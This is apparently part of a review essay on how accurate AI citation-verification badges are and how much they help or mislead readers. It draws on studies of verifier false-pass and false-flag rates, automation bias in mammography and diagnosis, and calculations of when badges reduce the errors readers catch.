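The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures. In this table, most of the extra answers people accepted after seeing one-sided explanations were correct, although Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) when they saw arguments for and against. Participants who saw both sides judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw the model's reasoning, while guessing would have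 scored 50%. Two-sided explanations look promising for anyone who most wants to avoid accepting errors, but groups of 25 are too small to establish the advantage.

### More detail about claims and evidence

PaperTrail, a system for answering questions about research papers, splits both the answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them to each other. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Participants edited two AI-written drafts about plans for exploring Mars while questioning a chatbot about four papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary display that linked sentences to source passages.

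PaperTrail used teal cards for claims that the chatbot's answer included and red cards for relevant claims that it left out. It also flagged evidence in the answer that did not closely resemble anything in the papers. The matching was automatic, so the study tested a machine verifier, but one with a much more elaborate display than a tick.

Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. Participants left 73% of the draft unchanged with the ordinary display and 75% with PaperTrail, which is no measurable difference. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and suggest that people under time pressure kept the draft even though they had become more doubtful.

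The amount of editing is a crude measure of whether people caught errors, because deleting one false number may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers rather than the draft being edited, so participants had to apply what they learned from one text to another. It was also slow, taking about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and participants rated it less usable than the ordinary display.

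Trust rose with coloured underlines and fell with PaperTrail, probably in part because most of the underlines were green, while PaperTrail drew attention to everything an answer had omitted. Neither change in trust shows that the display helped people find errors. Detail can also discourage checking, as when a diagram scoring each step of an AI's reasoning led people to open fewer links.

How a system displays its sources can matter even without labels. In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short argumentative essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. When answers contained many citations, people did better on an automated assessment of critical thinking if the source details appeared in a sidebar level with the sentences that cited them than if the details were listed below the answer or hidden behind a click. A verifier could offer the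 same convenience by placing the relevant passage beside each claim, although He and Liu did not test whether people detected bad citations.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) reports a user study in which people's trust in AI answers did not always match the quality of the answers. Some participants overlooked the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic. Readers who are confident but wrong may overlook a warning flag for the same reason.

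### When a named person did the checking

Labels can also report that a person checked the content. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a British university that gave students AI-generated podcasts, question-and-answer lists, and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant checked all the materials against the course documents before release, and the label read "AI-generated and academically verified".

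Feedback from 36 students suggests that they placed their trust in the graduate teaching assistant (GTA), whom they knew from tutorials. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to engage with the material without ending their scrutiny. One student reported becoming more critical and asking questions about depth instead of accuracy.

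Other students came closer to letting the label replace their own checking. One had been listening for mistakes until the label appeared, then "relaxed and actually learned". Another was glad to concentrate on understanding the material instead of checking facts. That was probably a sensible use of their time, because someone with more expertise had checked the material. The evidence is a researcher's notes from informal interviews after the exam, so it shows how some students thought about the label but not how much they checked.

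The exam results do not isolate the label's effect either. Marks on the half of the course with the new materials were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than the trend in the other half would predict, mainly because marks in the other half fell. No group received the same materials without verification, so the podcasts and quizzes could have produced the whole difference.

This kind of trust may not transfer to a machine. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 291 US adults' reactions to misinformation flags from automated and human fact-checkers. Trust depended partly on whether the interface made people think of machines as objective and precise, or as lacking human judgement. Participants understood a system better when it based its flags on evidence rather than on features of the text, but they were also more likely to think it lacked judgement. Explaining that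 a verifier compares claims with sources may therefore make its badges clearer without making them more trusted.

Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can remain after the checking behind it has declined. The teaching assistant spent about half an hour generating and checking each week's materials. If the course produced ten times as much material but allowed the same half hour, the checks could become cursory while the label stayed the same. A new AI model might also make different kinds of mistakes from those the assistant had learned to look for. Students who had stopped checking because of the label would then be worse off than if it had never existed. The study did not observe this, but the argument depends only on students noticing the label more readily than a decline in the checking.

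The paper recommends keeping a record of who checked what, and when. A machine's pass badge can also become outdated if a newspaper corrects an article after the verifier has read it. A date beside the badge would at least show readers how old the check is.

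## How often are citation verifiers wrong?

A verifier can give a false pass to an unsupported citation or a false flag to a supported one. The table shows how a hypothetical verifier might sort 1,000 citations, 100 of which do not support their claims.

| | Pass badge | Warning flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 810 | 90 (false flags) | 900 |
| Unsupported | 30 (false passes) | 70 | 100 |
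| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The rows give the error rates. The verifier passes 30 of the 100 unsupported citations (a false-pass rate of 30%) and flags 90 of the 900 supported ones (a false-flag rate of 10%). The columns give each badge's precision, or how often it is right. Of the 840 pass badges, 96% are on supported citations, but only 44% of the 160 warning flags are on unsupported ones. Readers mostly need the precision figures, because they see a badge and want to know whether to believe it.

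A verifier's accuracy alone doesn't give its error rates or its precision. For example, two verifiers could each check 1,000 citations, 100 of them unsupported, and be right 88% of the time. One might catch 70 of the unsupported citations and wrongly flag 90 supported ones, while the other catches only 16 and wrongly flags 36. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that GPT-4, used as a verifier, agreed with doctors 88% of the time about whether a source was relevant. A patient couldn't work out from that figure alone how often a tick would be wrong.

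### How common are unsupported citations?

The precision of a badge also depends on the base rate, the share of all citations that are unsupported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement. It covers the AI summaries that Google placed above its results for trending US searches in March and April 2026. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims, compared each one with the text of the cited pages, and judged 11.0% unsupported. It found that no cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%.

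The true share may be lower because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Timing also produced false flags. More than half of the claims about climate failed, largely because Google had reported live weather figures and the cited pages had changed before the researchers' software read them.

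Older systems answering medical questions did much worse. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a pipeline called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something their sources did not fully support. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported. An audit called DeepTRACE, described in *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, found that between about a quarter and a half of statements from AI search tools were unsupported, as were 97.5% of those from one tool that writes long reports. These audits used different questions and standards, so the figures do not show how quickly AI systems have improved.

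The next table applies the invented verifier to three base rates, keeping its error rates at 30% and 10%.

| Unsupported citations | Pass badges that are right | Warning flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 27% |
| 10% | 96% | 44% |
| 30% | 88% | 75% |

As the writing model improves, the same verifier's ticks become more reliable and its flags less reliable. A reader who learned to trust the flags on an old chatbot would find that most flags on a better one are false.

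When errors are rare, as invented references are in scientific papers, most of a verifier's flags can be wrong. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 tools that check whether a reference exists and has the right details, but not whether it supports a claim. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. On the main test set, where 54% of the references were bad, about 92% of its flags were right. If only 2% were bad, which the researchers consider realistic for conference submissions, about 16% of its flags would be right, and none of the other independent tools tested would do better.

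Even 2% may be too high an estimate of the share of references that are invented. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 17,000 papers on language technology, about 300 of which contained at least one invented citation. Most papers have dozens of references, so the share of individual references that were invented was presumably far below 2%.

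The verifiers tested in *HALLMARK* also differed widely in how often they flagged good references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught about 91% of the bad references, but Sonnet wrongly flagged 16% of the good ones and DeepSeek 70%. With access to bibliographic databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the bad references, up from 84%. But it also wrongly flagged 48% of the good ones, up from 41%, because it tended to flag a reference if even one database lacked it.

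A published error rate may also become inaccurate. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-flag rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's rate on the same test rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the online service that runs the model. If a company measures its verifier's error rate once and prints it beside the badge, the printed rate could be off by a factor of two within months.

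### Passing too much or certifying too little

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how many sound claims go without a tick when a verifier requires stronger evidence. The claims came from research papers written by AI agents, which had run experiments and saved the results in files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number. After excluding settings and extraction errors, they had human labels for 211 numerical claims. Annotators could trace 158 to the right result but not the other 53.

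In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but measured something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only the recorded duration of a step in seconds. Searching the files for a number is therefore a very poor check, and in this study it accepted about nine in ten of the untraceable claims.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that does not use a language model. It first finds every entry in the files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the claim with the words attached to each entry, such as its label and file name. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set attached to the entry, the score is

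|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of entries with long, general descriptions that would overlap with almost anything. The best entry must score at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the claim only if the original number scores higher than all of them.

One paper, for example, reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a results file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any of the altered numbers, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. The annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

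The researchers compared this checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the labelling guide, the claim and the three best-matching entries.

| | Language model | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable claims accepted (of 158) | about 150 | 78 |
| Untraceable claims accepted (of 53) | 19 (36%) | 7 (13%) |
| Accepted claims that were traceable | about 89% | 92% |

The language model's false-pass rate was nearly three times the strict checker's, but in this sample a pass from either was almost equally likely to be right, because the language model also accepted about twice as many good claims. A reader who sees only the ticks would mostly notice that the strict checker gives fewer of them, and would hardly notice the difference in quality.

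The strict checker's passes would probably have a clearer advantage over the language model's in whole papers, because the researchers deliberately included extra claims that the checker certified, and these were easy for the language model too. Among the claims that the checker did not certify, only 80% of the language model's passes were right. The extra claims also inflate the share of claims that the checker certifies. After correcting for them, the researchers estimate that it certifies just over a third of the traceable claims in a paper.

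Annotators could trace 80 of the 126 claims that the strict checker left uncertified, so most of its refusals are not evidence against the claim. In some cases the checker had found the right entry, but the sentence reported so many numbers that the matching words made up too small a share of the text. An interface that put an amber triangle on every uncertified claim would usually be wrong. It needs a third label, such as "could not confirm", to separate a failed search from evidence that the source differs from the claim. Google's old double-check feature used orange for both.

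The two methods work better together. Of the 129 claims not used to tune any method, 52 passed both checks, and 51 of those were traceable. A cautious design could give ticks only to claims that pass both checks and send the rest to a person. The annotators were members of the research team and all the papers came from one benchmark, so the exact rates may not hold for other documents.

### Why the audit of Google looks better

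Xu and colleagues report a much higher success rate for the verifier in their audit of Google. Two human annotators checked 100 of its verdicts, and their final labels agreed with 98 of them. Its task was easier in one respect, because Google's system writes its summaries from web pages, so most claims restate something the verifier can find on a cited page. A verifier tracing a number through an agent's files may find dozens of identical values and have to work out which experiment each one came from. Fang and colleagues are too sweeping about ordinary web answers when they write that current AI tools still cannot verify whether a source supports a claim, but they are closer to the truth about technical papers.

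The figure of 98 out of 100 is also a weaker guide to false passes than it appears. The verifier could give five verdicts, and the researchers checked 20 of each. Two of the five, clear support and vague support, count as passes. Both of the verifier's mistakes were among these 40 passes, where its verdicts were too favorable, so correcting for how often it gave each verdict reduces its accuracy to 95.6%.

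The verifier may only have overstated the support, for instance by calling vague support clear. But if both claims were unsupported, about 5% of the 87,204 claims it passed, or around 4,400, would be false passes. Since it flagged 10,816 claims, it would have missed about 29% of all the unsupported ones. The audit is therefore compatible with a false-pass rate anywhere from close to zero to not far below the language model's 36% in the study of AI-written papers. Researchers would need to check a much larger sample of passes to narrow that range.

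In a sample of 100 summaries, the step that splits text into claims missed 273 facts, about one in six, so those facts never reached the verifier. If a product worked this way, a summary could have a tick on every extracted claim and still contain unchecked statements.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistake

Error rates measured on a general set of citations can also understate the risk if a verifier's errors are correlated with those of the model that wrote the answer, meaning that the verifier tends to fail on the same claims.

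In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model would catch more errors than the model that wrote the material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In a new session, the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, while GPT-5.4, from a different company, found 64. The two reviews together found 85 because they caught partly different errors. Two reviews by the Claude model found 64.

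The two models still missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated, probably because some errors are hard for any current model to detect. Song cites a similar finding from a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using a different model. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A program determined which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its results by hand. The reviewers also had to look for any kind of error, a task that is harder to define than comparing a claim with a source.

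A second model also makes mistakes. Some of the false alarms in Song's experiment came from reviewers that called a real tool or feature non-existent, apparently because it was not in their training data. Reference checkers have the same weakness with recent papers. GPT-5.1's false-flag rate rose from 41% to 76% when Kim and colleagues tested it on papers from 2024 and 2025.

Asking the same model again does not reveal this kind of error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared how two AI judges, one using GPT-6 Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5, assessed the integrity of 30 AI-written papers. Each judge almost always repeated its earlier findings when it reassessed a paper, but the GPT judge passed 6 of the papers and the Claude judge passed 12. The judges also ran in different software, so the models may not account for the whole gap. Nobody has established which judge was closer to an expert's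 opinion.

Even unrelated models will agree on a false claim if they see the same misleading evidence. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920, but its search tool returned at most 20, with the message "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant could tell the user that only 20 existed, and a verifier would find that the tool's output supported the answer.

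Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on three kinds of misleading tool output and showed them to verifiers from three companies. With the original wording, the verifiers accepted the answers in all 90 judgements. When the wording disclosed what the tool had left out, they rejected the same answers all 90 times. For a fourth problem, in which the tool did not specify which of two numbering systems an identifier belonged to, the repair reduced acceptance only from 60% to 47%.

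Another test used 46 false answers that AI assistants had written. When verifiers saw only the tool's output, they accepted almost all of the answers, whether asked if the output supported them or if they were correct. When verifiers also had the missing facts but were asked only about support, they accepted 61%. When they had the facts and were asked about correctness, they accepted none, so they were able to recognise the errors but had lacked the information.

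A citation verifier could fail in the same way if it received half of a long report, or a web page whose tables the software had dropped, with no notice that anything was missing. Adding a verifier from another company would not help. The system would have to record how much of the source it had read and give that information to both the verifier and the reader.

### One badge for a whole document

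Checking every claim in a long report can take a lot of work, so an organisation may check a sample and approve the whole document if the sample is sound. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much evidence such an approval provides. They assume that the verifier never makes a mistake, which isolates the effect of checking too few claims.

Suppose a document contains n claims, f of them are unsupported, and the verifier checks b claims chosen at random. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims from n. Of these, C(n−f, b) include no unsupported claim, so the probability that the document passes is

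C(n−f, b) / C(n, b).

With one unsupported claim, this simplifies to (n−b)/n. If the verifier makes five checks, a document with 10 claims passes 50% of the time, and a document with 80 claims passes about 94% of the time.

The same model gives the chance that a passing document is sound. The table's last column assumes that half of all documents are entirely sound and the other half contain two unsupported claims each.

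| Claims in the document | Passes with one unsupported claim | Passes with two | Passing documents that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 75% | 55% | 64% |
| 40 | 88% | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 94% | 88% | 53% |

When a document of 80 claims passes verification, the chance that it is sound rises only from 50% to 53%. Adding true but unneeded claims makes a bad document more likely to pass without correcting anything in it. To keep the chance that a passing document is sound at 80% or more, the verifier would have to check 5 claims in a document of 10 and 40 in a document of 80.

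Checking every claim solves the sampling problem, but false flags then accumulate. Suppose a verifier followed Vaquill's rule that one unsupported material claim makes a whole response "Unverified". If it wrongly flagged 10% of sound claims and its errors were independent, a response with 10 sound claims would have a 35% chance of avoiding a false flag. A response with 80 sound claims would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance. Even with a false-flag rate of 1%, more than half of the 80-claim responses would be wrongly labeled "Unverified".

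Real answers would often fail such a rule for better reasons. In the audit of Google, the verifier judged at least one claim unsupported in 58% of the summaries, although it found support for 93% of the claims in the typical summary. The rule would give a summary with one doubtful claim out of twelve the same badge as the 64 summaries in which the verifier found no support for any claim.

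## How badly does a wrong badge mislead readers?

The harm from a wrong badge depends on what readers would have done without it, so researchers measuring that harm have to compare people who see a wrong badge with people who see none. Many experiments instead compare wrong badges with right ones, which overstates the harm because the difference also includes the benefit of the right badges.

No published experiment appears to have measured how badly wrong badges on AI citations mislead readers. The best evidence comes from studies of people who judged claims or read medical scans with help from a machine that was sometimes wrong.

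### Wrong fact-checks

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had based them on Wikipedia and designed them to fool people. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third instead saw a short ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT used the same paragraphs and was right on 78% of the claims.

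| What participants saw | Correct, all claims | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

A wrong explanation lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with seeing the claim alone, and a right one raised it by 26. At those rates, explanations would do more good than harm if more than about 35% of them were right. Compared with reading the paragraphs, however, a wrong explanation lowered accuracy by 19 points and a right one raised it by only 8, so about 70% would have to be right. Both thresholds assume that people would react the same way to a less accurate machine. Readers who would otherwise have consulted the source therefore have more to lose than those who would have guessed.

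Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they gave little sign of noticing a problem. Some said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Participants took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs. One other group saw arguments for both sides, and another saw the explanation together with the paragraphs. Both groups were less likely to follow wrong explanations, but neither was more accurate than the group that saw only the paragraphs.

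These figures combine false claims that ChatGPT labeled true with true claims that it labeled false. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate figure for the second kind of error. Its 2,159 American participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some also saw ChatGPT's assessment below each headline. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It did much worse with the 20 true headlines, labeling three true, four false and 13 unsure.

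Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was 13 percentage points lower among people who saw its fact-checks than among people who saw none. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9 points higher. An "unsure" verdict is therefore not necessarily neutral, and some readers might find a label such as "could not confirm" reassuring. The 9-point increase is based on only two headlines, though, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points.

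Overall, ChatGPT's assessments did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people improved this ability by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so its assessments could rarely do the same. It also never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not measure how that error affects readers.

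### Wrong advice to doctors

Experiments with radiologists separate the two kinds of error more clearly. An AI tool that misses a cancer in effect gives a false pass, and one that marks healthy tissue gives a false flag. As with other alarms, though, the absence of a mark is less noticeable than a green tick.

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment does not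 measure the loss in accuracy relative to having no suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reported at the time. Some would probably have misjudged several of the 12 difficult cases on their own, so we can't attribute the full drop, from 82.3% to 45.5%, to the wrong suggestions.

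A newer British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they reread them with a commercial AI tool, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked.

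The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed (10 of 14) when reading without AI, and 39% (between five and six) with it. Readers did better with AI on the cases that the tool wrongly flagged. The median reader correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it.

The scores may explain this odd result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a cancer-free case in which the tool marked two regions with scores of 35 and a third with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with AI. Readers may have taken a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance about a region that had worried them. A badge reading "35% doubtful" could similarly reassure someone who already suspected a citation.

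Readers may also have been more reluctant in general to report a cancer in the second round, which would reduce both the cancers they found and the false alarms they raised. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the mammograms twice without it, so the study cannot rule out an effect of practice, memory or fatigue. If readers did become more reluctant overall, the tool's failure to flag cancers would have done somewhat less damage than the fall from 71% to 39% suggests.

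Eye-tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations when the tool had missed a cancer, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without AI. That small a change seems unlikely to explain why cancer detections fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided not to report it, much as people in older experiments looked at the right gauge and still followed the wrong advice.

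Less experienced readers seem more vulnerable to false flags. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in a blood vessel, once with AI and once without. On the scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions.

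Even for the inexperienced readers, these figures do not show how many would have made a wrong diagnosis. A reader who no longer calls a scan unremarkable may only want a colleague to look at it. To use the distinction made for citations, some readers may have obeyed the flag, while others may have treated it as a reason to check again.

Other medical studies also found that wrong advice does harm, but their figures are harder to compare. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate at diagnosis than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is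 harder to verify. If this is true of citations, false passes will be most persuasive on long technical reports, where readers most need help.

Two trials tested doctors who used ChatGPT. The medical digest NEJM Clinician describes one with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower than the group with error-free suggestions. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from these errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how well the physicians would have scored on their own.

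The other trial tested something much closer to a reliability badge. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group of the physicians also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light with each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. This group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark.

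The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that a machine's assessment of another machine can improve people's decisions. But the score combines all six cases, so it does not show how physicians did in any case where the traffic light was wrong. Part of the improvement may also have come from knowing ChatGPT's general accuracy.

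### Are false passes worse than false flags?

The next table shows the results that include a comparison with people judging without a machine's verdict. Each row shows how often people were right.

| Task | The machine's error | Without a verdict | With the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancers, experienced readers | False pass | 71% | 39% |
| Catching wrong AI answers about an article | Mostly false passes | about 74% | about 41% |
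| Clearing cancer-free mammograms, experienced readers | False flag | 21% | 39% |
| Clearing brain scans, inexperienced readers | False flag | 63% | 23% |
| Clearing brain scans, very experienced readers | False flag | 63% | 63% |
| Believing true headlines | False flag | not comparable | 13 points lower |
| Judging claims based on Wikipedia | Both kinds | 49% | 35% |

The second row, from the experiment by Irons and colleagues, overstates the effect of the verdicts because people with the AI check could not open the article. But some of the checks correctly identified the error, so people might have been misled more if every check had missed it.

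False passes caused a loss of roughly 32 to 33 points in both results. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the tasks have so little in common. The effects of false flags vary much more, from a loss of 40 points to a gain of 18. People who could judge the scan for themselves often overruled a false flag, while novices and headline readers, who had less basis for their own judgment, were more inclined to believe it.

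Readers are also more likely to discover a false flag than a false pass, because a flag gives them a reason to open the source. Taib and colleagues make a similar argument in *Radiology*, according to AuntMinnie. They advise developers to focus on reducing missed cancers because human readers may dismiss false alarms, but they warn against simply adding more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for a case with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

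This advice suits citations only if readers open the flagged sources. In *RefVerifier* (2026), 11 people tried a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts. They strongly agreed that they would re-check a "Not Supported" verdict, and they were reluctant to accept a "Support" verdict without review. Those are the right intentions, but people's reports of their own checking tend to be much more favorable than records of it. Anyone who did review every "Support" verdict would save little time by using the tool.

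No study appears to have directly tested how wrong badges on AI citations affect readers. Such a test would show different readers the same sound and unsound citations with a tick, a warning or no badge, assigned regardless of whether the citation was sound. Irons and colleagues did not vary the correctness of the AI check independently of the answers. Warren and colleagues varied displayed confidence independently of correctness, but their participants had no sources to open. The physicians' traffic light came from separate models, but it rated medical recommendations instead of comparing claims with documents.

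### What happens after readers discover an error?

A reader who catches a false pass may stop trusting the verifier, even when its verdicts are correct. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers, and the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

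Confidence was normally informative, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. For one group, however, questions 11 to 15 all had wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%. The remaining 45 questions followed the normal pattern again. After the five confident errors, this group bet about 5 cents per question and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors.

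In a further experiment that varied the number of confident errors, people who saw five of them relearned how to use the confidence figures but remained less willing to bet on them. After question 40, they judged 90% of answers correctly, almost the same as the 92% among people who had seen no such errors. Their average bet was 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets.

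A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence, which resemble false flags. This group reduced its bets less than the group that saw confident errors, but after the misleading answers it won only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for people who saw neither. False flags may therefore harm later decisions nearly as much as false passes, even if they provoke less distrust.

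Distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When all the confident errors were in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. A lawyer who finds a false tick on a court case might become warier of ticks on medical papers, which makes sense if the same verifier assigned both.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the lower bets as damage. In the game they were, because the system had become reliable again, but the participants couldn't have known that. Someone who has just seen five confident errors in a row has good reason to be careful, and if a verifier really does pass a third of bad citations, lower trust in it would be an improvement. The game also revealed the truth after every question, whereas most readers of AI answers will never discover that a tick was false, so it won't lower their trust.

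### An illustrative calculation

Even a verifier that makes many mistakes can help readers find more unsupported citations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and a verifier passes 36% of those and 97% of the rest. These pass rates are close to those of the language model that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested on AI-written papers. The readers' behaviour in this example is invented.

| | Pass badge | Warning flag | Total |
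|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| Unsupported | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 909 | 91 | 1,000 |

Only 4% of pass badges are wrong, and 70% of flags are right. Suppose readers check 5% of passed citations and 80% of flagged ones, and recognise 90% of the unsupported citations they check. They will make about 118 checks, 45 on passed citations and 73 on flagged ones. They will catch about 48 errors, about 46 among the flagged citations and one or two among the passed ones. If they checked 118 citations at random, they would catch about 11.

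The badges have more than quadrupled the number of errors caught per check, but about 34 unsupported citations still have a tick that no reader has overturned. Whether readers are better off overall depends on how many citations they would have checked without badges.

Let a be the false-pass rate, p the share of passed citations that readers check, and f the share of flagged citations that they check. A fraction a of the unsupported citations have a pass badge and the rest have a flag, so the share of unsupported citations that readers check is

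a × p + (1 − a) × f.

Readers without badges who check a share c of all citations, chosen without regard to quality, will check the same share of the unsupported ones. Badges therefore reduce the number of errors caught if

c > a × p + (1 − a) × f.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.80, or 53%. The badges lead readers to catch fewer errors if they would otherwise have checked more than 53% of the citations, and more errors if they would have checked less than that. This threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, the false-flag rate, or readers' skill at recognising errors, as long as that skill is the same with and without badges. The false-flag rate doesn't matter because false flags take up readers' time but don't hide errors.

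| Share of citations checked without badges | Errors caught without badges | Errors caught with badges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 |
| 10% | 9 | 48 |
| 25% | 23 | 48 |
| 53% | 48 | 48 |
| All | 90 | 48 |

Most readers of AI answers open so few links that they are far below the threshold. The participants Ouyang and Narechania observed were mostly satisfied with a chatbot's answers even when its references were less accurate. Readers like these already check little, so a badge can't reduce their checking much. A lawyer who used to open every link would miss 42 more errors after adopting the same habits, but would make 882 fewer checks. False passes therefore do harm mainly because badges replace checking, and the harm falls on the most careful readers.

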